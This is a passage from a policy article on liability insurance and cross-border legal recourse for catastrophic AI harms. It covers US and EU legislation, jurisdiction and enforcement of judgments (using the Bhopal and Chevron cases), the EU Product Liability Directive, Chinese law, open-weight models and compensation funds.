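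The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, is closer to the auditing model. It would make the largest developers hire licensed private verifiers, who would report to federal overseers. The bill would not require insurance, but Weil says an amendment could add that requirement. If the bill does not pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

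States have tried versions of the same idea. California's Senate Bill 813, which failed in 2026, would have protected developers from tort claims if the developers met a private organisation's standards. Connecticut passed a law that year creating a pilot programme with up to five approved verifiers, whose certificates would help a company in court without giving it full immunity. A certificate that reduces liability also reduces the losses an insurer would have to cover, so legislators who want both certification and insurance should combine them carefully.

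### Prices, loopholes and competitors

Schwarcz and Wolff doubt whether insurers can recognise a careful developer, and their doubts apply to most of these designs. Weil answers that insurers do not need to know the exact probability of a catastrophe. They need a price at which they are willing to offer cover, and they can charge more when a model is hard to evaluate. Policies would last a year, and a new frontier training run or a decision to publish a model's weights would trigger a fresh assessment.

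The coronavirus pandemic offers some support for requiring insurers to name catastrophic risks explicitly. Trout found that life insurers, who had included pandemics in their models, coped fairly well. Many insurers that covered businesses for lost income had not planned for long lockdowns and lost heavily. Some thought they had excluded pandemics, but courts disagreed. A law that listed AI catastrophes and banned their exclusion would at least force insurers to think about them. It would not make their estimates accurate, since they would lack the kind of historical records that life insurers had for epidemics.

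The main reason to require insurance from developers that can pay $2 billion themselves is outside scrutiny, which a captive (an insurer owned by the company it insures) cannot provide. Banning captives may not be enough, because a developer could buy a policy from a highly rated insurer that then passes the whole risk back to the developer's captive through reinsurance. Companies often use this arrangement, called fronting, to satisfy insurance laws. The requirement would therefore have to limit how much risk could return to the developer. A mutual has a milder version of the same problem, since a member that supplied 60% of the mutual's money would mostly be insuring itself.

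Competitors that own an insurer together could also use it to fix prices or exclude a newcomer. A 1945 American statute exempts the business of insurance from much of federal competition law where states regulate it, but the exemption does not protect boycotts, and a safety agreement between developers may not count as insurance. Friedman thinks courts would probably accept genuine cooperation on safety, but suggests an explicit exemption to remove doubt. Conditions that delay a release are the hardest case, because delay might be the most useful precaution available and is also what a cartel would want. A public regulator could approve such conditions individually.

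Smaller developers would find the premium harder to afford. A company with $300 million of annual revenue could not easily pay $160 million for a $2 billion policy. Trout suggests that the required cover could grow with a developer's activity, which would help small companies but leave victims with less protection if one of them built a highly dangerous model. Weil's approach would require the same cover for models with the same capabilities, whoever built them. A government that wanted more competition could subsidise the premium instead of reducing the cover, and could require the mutual to accept any developer that met its published standards. Trout argues that allowing captives would be worse for small developers, because the largest companies would insure themselves and leave the others without an insurer.

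Insurers might also press legislatures to limit developers' liability, which would save insurers money, though Trout cites a study of American tort reforms in the 1970s and 1980s that found surprisingly little evidence of such influence. The more serious concern is that governments might leave safety to insurers and never build their own expertise. Trout acknowledges this danger but notes that private rules can also lead to public ones, as when car insurers lobbied for airbags. The history of nuclear power suggests that private inspectors achieve more when a regulator can shut down a plant.

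Weil says that the government would need only to set the minimum cover and check that insurers are solvent and behave properly, without judging whether a model is safe. That would be true of a flat requirement of $2 billion, but if the requirement grew with dangerous capabilities, somebody would have to decide which capabilities a model has. If insurers decided, they would be setting the size of the policies they sell, and a government without its own experts could not tell whether they had set it correctly.

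## Reaching developers and victims in other countries

A government can enforce an insurance requirement against developers in its own territory, but developers elsewhere may ignore it. If one of those developers causes harm, there may be no court that can make it compensate the victims.

Suppose a Californian company trains a model, runs it on rented servers in Singapore, and sells access to European customers through a subsidiary in Ireland. A water company in Portugal uses the model to control a treatment plant. The model makes an error and adds a poisonous dose of a chemical to a city's drinking water, killing 200 people. The victims' families have no contract with the developer, so nobody has agreed in advance where they can sue or which law applies.

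### Which court, and whose law

The families would probably sue at home first. An EU regulation lets them sue the Irish subsidiary in Portugal, where the harm occurred, and Ireland would have to enforce the judgment, but the subsidiary may own very little. Portugal's own rules apply to the Californian parent, and they let Portuguese courts hear a claim if some of the facts behind it occurred in Portugal. The families could also sue in Singapore, but they would gain little, because the witnesses are in Portugal and the developer's records and most of its money are in California.

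A Californian court has jurisdiction over a Californian company and can order broad disclosure of its internal documents. Lawyers there often work for a share of any money recovered. However, American judges can dismiss a case that a foreign court could hear more conveniently, under a doctrine called *forum non conveniens*. The US Supreme Court held in 1981 that a foreign claimant's choice of an American court deserves less weight than an American's.

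A Portuguese court would choose the governing law under a 2007 EU regulation known as Rome II. Its general rule is to apply the law of the country where the damage occurs, regardless of where the defendant acted or where the indirect consequences are felt. A victim's daughter who lives in France would therefore claim under Portuguese law. If a cyberattack did damage in 30 countries, the laws of all 30 could apply.

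Rome II's separate rule for defective products applies the law of the country where the victim lived, if the product was on sale there. A Portuguese resident and a Brazilian tourist who drank the same water could then have claims under different laws. If the developer could not reasonably have foreseen its product being sold in the country whose law would apply, the law of the developer's own country applies instead.

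The governing law also determines how much a developer owes for each death. Suppose an accident would kill 200 people, and courts would award $5 million per death under Californian law and $250,000 under Portuguese law. The developer would owe $1 billion under Californian law and $50 million under Portuguese law. If the yearly chance of the accident is 1% and extra testing would halve it, the testing would reduce the developer's expected liability by $5 million a year under Californian law but only $250,000 under Portuguese law. Applying the victims' own law respects their country's choices, but it gives developers less reason to prevent deaths in countries with low awards.

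### Bhopal and Ecuador

On the night of 2 December 1984, gas leaked from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. The American company Union Carbide owned just over half of the subsidiary that ran the plant. India's government took over the victims' claims and sued Union Carbide in New York in 1985. The company asked the judge to send the case to India. He agreed in May 1986, on condition that the company accept the Indian courts' jurisdiction and pay whatever they awarded after fair proceedings. An appeal court removed the second condition in 1987.

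India then claimed about $3.3 billion in an Indian court. In February 1989, before any trial, the country's Supreme Court approved a settlement of $470 million, about 14% of the claim. Officials eventually recognised more than 5,000 deaths and half a million injuries, far more than the numbers used to set the settlement. Split equally among them, the money would have come to less than $1,000 per victim. The government asked the Supreme Court for more money in 2010, and the court refused in March 2023.

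In the second case, residents of Ecuador's Amazon region sued the oil company Texaco in New York in 1993 over polluted land and water. Texaco argued that the case belonged in Ecuador. The American courts finally dismissed the suit in 2002, after Texaco agreed to accept Ecuadorian jurisdiction. By then Texaco had merged with Chevron. In 2011 an Ecuadorian court ordered Chevron to pay about $18 billion, which the country's highest court reduced to $9.5 billion in 2013.

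Chevron had almost no assets to seize in Ecuador, so the residents tried to enforce the judgment in Canada, Brazil and Argentina, and failed in all three. In 2014 a federal judge in New York found that their American lawyer, Steven Donziger, had obtained the judgment through fraud and bribery, and barred him and the residents' representatives from enforcing it in the United States. An arbitration tribunal in The Hague also found fraud in 2018, and in November 2025 it ordered Ecuador to pay Chevron about $220 million.

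The findings of fraud make the Chevron case poor evidence that a company can escape a judgment obtained honestly. But after three decades of litigation, the residents had collected nothing from the judgment, and no court had produced a reliable estimate of the damage.

The Portuguese families could face the same sequence. The developer might persuade a Californian judge to dismiss their case so that it could be heard in Portugal, and then contest the Portuguese judgment when the families tried to enforce it in California. The judge could reduce this risk by dismissing the case only if the developer promised to pay any fair judgment, a condition that the appeal court removed in the Bhopal case.

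Sometimes the sequence ends with payment. After a helicopter crashed in China in 1994, the Chinese claimants sued the manufacturer, Robinson, in its home state of California. Robinson had the case sent to China and lost there. In August 2009, 15 years after the crash, a federal court in California enforced the $6.5 million Chinese judgment. Childress (2009) noted at the time that lawyers had generally believed American courts would not enforce Chinese judgments.

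### Taking a judgment abroad

For court judgments, the nearest equivalent of the New York Convention is the *Convention on the Recognition and Enforcement of Foreign Judgments* (2019), drafted by the Hague Conference on Private International Law (HCCH). A court in one member state must enforce another member's judgment without reconsidering the merits. It may refuse for reasons such as fraud, inadequate notice to the defendant or a manifest conflict with public policy. It may also refuse to enforce punitive damages, so awards like those Weil proposes for near misses might be collectable only in the country where they were made.

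The convention might not help the families much. It covers judgments for death, injury and damage to physical property if the act that directly caused the harm took place in the country whose court gave the judgment, wherever the harm occurred. The Portuguese court would apply Portuguese law because people died in Portugal, but the convention might not cover its judgment because the developer trained the model in California and ran it in Singapore. The families' lawyers could argue that a model that sends commands to a Portuguese plant acts in Portugal, but no court has settled this.

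The judgment would also qualify if the developer had its headquarters in Portugal, if the claim arose from the work of a Portuguese branch, or if the developer had argued the merits there without contesting jurisdiction. A branch counts only if it is not a separate company, so the developer can avoid meeting the branch condition by using subsidiaries.

The two main AI powers are also outside the system. The Dutch government's treaty database, Verdragenbank, lists seven parties to the *Convention on the recognition and enforcement of foreign judgments*: the European Union, the United Kingdom, Ukraine, Uruguay, Albania, Montenegro and Andorra. The United States signed in March 2022 but has not ratified, and China has not signed.

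The convention leaves countries free to enforce more judgments than it requires, and California does. Its courts generally enforce foreign money judgments if the proceedings were fair and the foreign court had a proper basis for jurisdiction, even if the other country would not enforce California's judgments. The families would have a reasonable chance there, but they would have to defend the Portuguese court's jurisdiction, and any part of the judgment meant as punishment would probably be unenforceable.

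### Between the United States and China

American courts have become fairly willing to enforce Chinese judgments. Wang (2026), in *Foreign Judgments in U.S. Courts*, found 65 American lawsuits involving Chinese judgments between January 2013 and June 2023, nearly half of them filed since 2021. Most requests to collect money came from Chinese citizens pursuing other Chinese citizens who had assets, such as houses, in the United States. Courts granted most of the requests they decided on the merits, but few requests got that far, often because the claimant could not deliver the legal papers to the debtor.

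The results were much less predictable when companies were already fighting the same dispute in both countries and one tried to use a Chinese judgment to stop the American case. Wang found that these disputes often had a political side, and some were between technology companies at the centre of the two countries' rivalry. A lawsuit over a frontier model would be more like these disputes than like a suit over an unpaid loan.

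Chinese courts once refused almost all American judgments, but this began to change in 2017, when a court in Wuhan enforced a Californian one. Chinese courts recognised 32 foreign judgments from 2016 to 2025, compared with two in the previous decade, according to figures in Transnational Litigation Blog's *Chinese Judgments Go Global*. JTN's *China Dispute Resolution Newsletter* (2026) reports a far higher total from China's Supreme People's Court, 972 for 2025 alone. The court's total probably includes many divorce judgments, which Chinese courts recognise under easier rules.

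According to Legal 500, a legal directory, China has signed treaties on civil judicial assistance with 41 countries, and 40 of the treaties are in force. France, Italy and Spain have such treaties with China, but the United States does not. When no treaty applies, a Chinese court deciding whether to enforce a foreign judgment considers whether the other country's courts could enforce a Chinese one. Ordinary American judgments, including those on product liability, are now likely to be enforceable in China, according to China Justice Observer, a website on Chinese law. It also reports very few attempts to enforce them, so there is little evidence either way.

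Chinese courts can refuse to enforce foreign judgments that harm the country's sovereignty, security or public interest, and they may strike out damages that exceed the actual loss. They would be very unlikely to let American victims seize the computers of a leading Chinese AI developer that the government considers strategically important. An American court might be almost as reluctant to let Chinese victims seize OpenAI's computers.

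### Europe's new product liability rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the revised Product Liability Directive, gives victims someone to sue inside the EU when the maker is elsewhere. It covers software placed on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026, including software used over the internet, and treats the software's developer as its manufacturer. The maker of a component can also be liable, so in Tran's example of a medical chatbot built on another company's model, that model's developer could owe damages if the model was defective.

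If the manufacturer is outside the EU, victims can also sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU. If neither exists, they can sue a company that handles at least two of storing, packing, addressing and shipping the product, though this helps little when the product is software. A distributor becomes liable if it cannot name a responsible company in the EU, or its own supplier, within a month of a victim's request. The same rule covers some online marketplaces.

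In the Portuguese case, the Irish subsidiary might count as the importer. The EU's AI Act also requires most foreign developers of general-purpose models to appoint a representative in the EU, and that representative might be liable too. But neither the directive nor the AI Act requires these companies to have enough money or insurance to pay damages, so a developer could appoint a small firm that a single death claim would bankrupt.

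Only people can claim, and only for certain losses. The table shows how the rules apply to the water accident and to two losses from a cyberattack.

| Loss | Covered? |
|---|---|
| Deaths, injuries and medically recognised psychological harm | Yes |
| A family's ruined washing machine | Yes |
| A family's corrupted photographs | Yes |
| The water company's ruined pumps | No, because they are used only for business |
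| A hospital's corrupted patient records | No, because they are used for professional purposes |
| Hotels' cancelled bookings | No |
| The city's emergency spending | No |

A claimant must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. Once a claim is plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and it presumes a defect if the manufacturer refuses. It can also presume a defect, causation or both if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that they are likely. The manufacturer can try to rebut these presumptions.

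The directive also does not reduce a manufacturer's liability when a third party contributed to the damage, so the developer of a defective model would owe victims just as much if a criminal had used the model in an attack. Neither contracts nor national laws may limit what victims can recover. Germany's old law capped liability for deaths and injuries from the same defect at €85 million. If a defect had killed 10,000 people, that would have been about €8,500 per death.

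The directive's main weakness for frontier AI is its defence for unknown risks. A manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available while the product was under its control. A developer whose model failed in a completely new way would certainly raise this defence. Countries can remove it in some circumstances. According to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), Finland will continue to exclude the defence, while Germany will keep it except for genetic engineering.

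Member states must write the directive into their own laws by 9 December, and many will be late. The law firm Reed Smith counted three that had finished by late summer 2026 (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), 12 with draft laws, seven at an early stage and five with no known progress. Germany's parliament passed its law in October (*Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, 2026). Sweden's bill would take effect on 1 January 2027, more than three weeks late (Sveriges riksdag, *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag*, 2026). Five days before the deadline, Austria's government had not submitted a bill to parliament, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026).

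Portugal was one of the five countries with no known progress. If it still had no law implementing the directive when the water accident happened, the families could not rely on the directive against the developer, because an EU directive does not directly bind private companies. Portuguese judges would have to interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as possible. If that failed, the families might be able to sue Portugal for the compensation they had lost.

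The directive also does little about accidents before release. A manufacturer is not liable if it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service in the EU, so the directive would probably not cover an internal test in California that went wrong and damaged European computers. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) connects recent incidents of this kind with renewed calls for separate AI liability rules. Members of the European Parliament disagreed in October about whether to revive them, according to *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026).

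### What Chinese developers face

China's Civil Code makes producers liable for defective products without proof of fault, and adds punitive damages if a producer knowingly sells a defective product that causes death or serious injury. But AI may not count as a product. In a decision reported in January 2026, the Hangzhou Internet Court ruled on a case in which a chatbot gave a user inaccurate information about a university and promised him 100,000 yuan (about $14,000) if it was wrong. The court classified generative AI as a service, required the user to prove fault and rejected his claim. The court's reasoning might not apply to a model that controls a machine, but it gives Chinese developers a good argument against strict liability.

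Foreign victims would also have trouble getting evidence. China's Data Security Law forbids companies to give data stored in China to a foreign court without official approval. A European court could presume that a Chinese developer's model was defective if the developer withheld its records, but the victims would still have to find the developer's assets to collect the judgment.

Victims' chances of collecting damages from a foreign developer depend heavily on what property it has outside its home country. Alibaba has shares listed in New York and data centres in Europe and Southeast Asia, so a judgment creditor could look for assets to seize there. DeepSeek is a private company in Hangzhou with few known assets abroad. The threat of a foreign lawsuit over an accident of the same size should therefore worry Alibaba much more than DeepSeek.

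China does not require frontier AI developers to insure against catastrophe, and no Chinese developer is publicly known to have such cover. The state-controlled insurer PICC has only piloted policies for much smaller risks. But China already requires companies in dangerous industries, such as mining and hazardous chemicals, to carry liability insurance for workplace accidents. The government could introduce a similar requirement for AI without negotiating with other countries.

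### Insurance as a condition of entry

Insurance can help victims where courts cannot because it gives them a company closer to home to collect from. The EU could forbid developers to sell frontier models there without a certificate from an insurer authorised in the EU, much as ports turn away tankers that have no insurance certificate. If victims could sue that insurer directly, the Portuguese families could collect from an insurer in Munich without going to court in California or Hangzhou.

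European drivers have used a similar system since the 1950s. Under the Green Card scheme, which covers more than 40 countries, a person hit by a foreign car can claim through an insurers' bureau in their own country. The bureau pays the victim and recovers the money from the driver's insurer abroad. An AI bureau could do the same, but motor bureaux can trust one another to pay because car accidents are small and frequent. That trust may be harder to establish for large, rare AI catastrophes.

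Developers would accept the requirement if the market were worth enough to them. Insurance with $2 billion of cover might cost $160 million a year. A developer that made $2 billion a year in Europe would pay, but one that made $50 million would probably leave. The danger would remain after it left, because a criminal can attack Portugal with a model that nobody sells there. A port can make a spill on its coast less likely by turning away an uninsured tanker, but a country has no equivalent control over a model running abroad.

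Reinsurers might influence companies that have no interest in the European market. Suppose PICC sold a Chinese developer a $500 million policy and passed $400 million of the risk to reinsurers in Munich, Zurich and London. The reinsurers could demand the same tests they demanded of American developers, without any agreement between governments. Reinsurers usually take a share of many policies at once and do not inspect each customer, but they negotiate unusually large risks individually.

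An insurance centre's rules can affect customers all over the world. From March 2023, Lloyd's of London required insurers in its market to exclude the most damaging state-backed attacks from the cyber policies they sell worldwide. That rule reduced cover but did not require anyone to improve security. Reinsurers have more experience removing a risk from their policies in many countries than making companies there safer.

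A Chinese developer could also do without foreign reinsurers. China has its own large state-controlled reinsurer, and the government could guarantee a policy itself. Chinese officials might object to foreign engineers inspecting a frontier model, just as American officials would object to Chinese engineers doing so. Reinsurers would have the most influence in countries that have AI companies but no large insurance industry.

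### The tankers that left

In December 2022 the G7 countries and their allies barred their insurers from covering tankers that carried Russian crude oil sold for more than $60 a barrel. For a tanker carrying 700,000 barrels, selling at a market price of $75 instead of $60 would bring in an extra $10.5 million per voyage, many times the annual cost of the ship's liability insurance.

Many owners gave up the insurance. In 2024 the International Group of shipowners' clubs told a British parliamentary committee that about 800 tankers had left its members because of the price cap. By December 2025 the EU had put almost 600 ships on its sanctions list for helping Russia avoid the restrictions. Russian insurers, backed by a state-owned reinsurer, replaced some of the lost cover. Other ships carried fake insurance certificates. In 2025 journalists exposed Ro Marine, a company registered in Norway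 that had sold them to tankers in the Russian trade.

When such a ship causes damage, jurisdiction can again be a problem. In December 2024 the *Eagle S*, a tanker that Finnish authorities linked to the shadow fleet, dragged its anchor across cables between Finland and Estonia. In October 2025 a Helsinki court dismissed the criminal case against its officers because the damage had occurred outside Finland's territorial waters.

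The price cap was an unusually expensive condition, and it was meant to cut Russia's income, not to improve safety. Shipowners had accepted the clubs' ordinary safety conditions for decades. Similarly, a developer might accept an insurer's demand for a $20 million audit but move abroad to avoid a delay that would give a rival $9 billion of profit. Moving is also easier if another country wants to attract AI companies and offers its own insurance certificates.

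### Models with public weights

In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data, and the app disappeared from Italian app stores. Anyone in Italy could still download the weights of DeepSeek's R1 model and run it on their own computers. A ban on uninsured models would likewise not stop people from downloading and running models whose weights are public.

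Published weights are also expensive to insure because the risk continues after the developer has stopped working on the model. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing a $2 billion claim in its first year, and the chance falls by a fifth each year as newer models replace it. Expected claims are $20 million in the first year and about $89 million over ten years. If the insurer holds $2 billion of capital for this risk alone, at 8% a year, the capital costs another $1.6 billion over the decade. The total is almost $1.7 billion for a $2 billion policy. For a model that the developer runs itself and retires after two years, the total would be $356 million.

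An insurer could limit the cost by covering less of the risk at once or by using the same capital to back hurricane policies too. Because nobody can withdraw published weights, developers would have to meet safety conditions before release, such as independent testing by experts who try to remove the model's safeguards. After release, the best remaining policyholders are the companies that run the model for others. A cloud company could require its customers to insure any highly capable model they run on its computers. This requirement wouldn't reach criminals who use their own hardware, but the largest models need more computing power than most criminals own.

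The Product Liability Directive exempts some of these developers because it does not apply to free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A university that publishes a model for research would normally be exempt. It is less clear whether a company is exempt when it gives away a model's weights to attract customers for its paid services. If another company builds a commercial product on an exempt model, victims can sue that company, but it may be far smaller than the model's developer.

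### A compensation fund across borders

If victims cannot reach the developer, a fund could pay them first and pursue the developer later. Tran considers three models for such a fund: no-fault compensation for vaccine injuries, the International Monetary Fund and the layered cover in the nuclear conventions.

Vaccine injury compensation has the strongest record of working across borders without a new treaty. COVAX, the international programme that supplied Covid vaccines to poorer countries, offered compensation for serious injuries in 92 countries and territories. A levy of $0.10 a dose funded the scheme, and a subsidiary of the insurer Chubb handled the claims. Claimants did not have to prove fault, but those who accepted payment gave up the right to sue. Tran points out that such schemes can work even in countries with weak courts. But governments joined COVAX's scheme partly because they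 wanted the vaccines, and there is no comparable supply of AI that would lead them to join a fund.

A levy could pay for accidents of moderate size. If frontier developers had combined revenue of $150 billion a year, a 0.5% levy would raise $750 million, enough to pay $250,000 for each of 3,000 deaths. A million deaths at the same rate would cost $250 billion, or more than 300 years of levies. A levy based only on revenue would also give developers little reason to be careful.

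The IMF is a weaker model. It lends to governments in financial trouble and does not compensate victims. Tran uses it to show that countries can prepare to act together in a fast-moving crisis. An AI version might lend to a country whose power grid had failed, but unless the scheme also gave someone a claim against the developer responsible, that developer would pay nothing.

In western Europe, the revised nuclear conventions require €700 million from the operator, at least €500 million from the country where the reactor stands, and €300 million from the member states together. Tran objects that minimum amounts like these could exclude countries with little capital or weak insurance markets. The minimums could instead apply to frontier developers, wherever their victims live, so that a poorer country could join without insuring anything itself.

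Tran also worries that placing all liability on one party would ruin the small companies that build on other companies' models, and thinks choosing the right party may be close to impossible. The choice is easier for catastrophes than for AI harm in general, because only a few companies train the most capable models and they have far more money than their customers. The choice is still very difficult when someone has altered a model with public weights, because the alteration, rather than the original developer's work, may have caused the harm.

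Tran argues that under a state guarantee, governments would pay for losses while private companies kept the profits. Tran also argues that the case for a guarantee is weaker than in a pandemic, because a slow response to an AI incident may do less harm. That may be true of a biased hiring system, but it is wrong for a spreading cyberattack on hospitals, where victims may need money within days. Governments could lend a fund the money for immediate payments and require developers to repay the loan.

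The EU's Product Liability Directive already allows member states to use or create compensation schemes for victims who cannot collect because the responsible company is bankrupt or nobody is liable. These schemes should preferably not use public revenue. Portugal, for example, could fund one by charging AI companies that sell there. To recover what it paid victims, the fund could require each developer to agree to arbitration as a condition of selling in Portugal. It could then ask courts in California or Hangzhou to enforce an arbitral award. The United States and China have both promised to enforce such awards, but neither has promised to enforce Portuguese court judgments. The fund still could not recover money from developers that sold nothing in Portugal.
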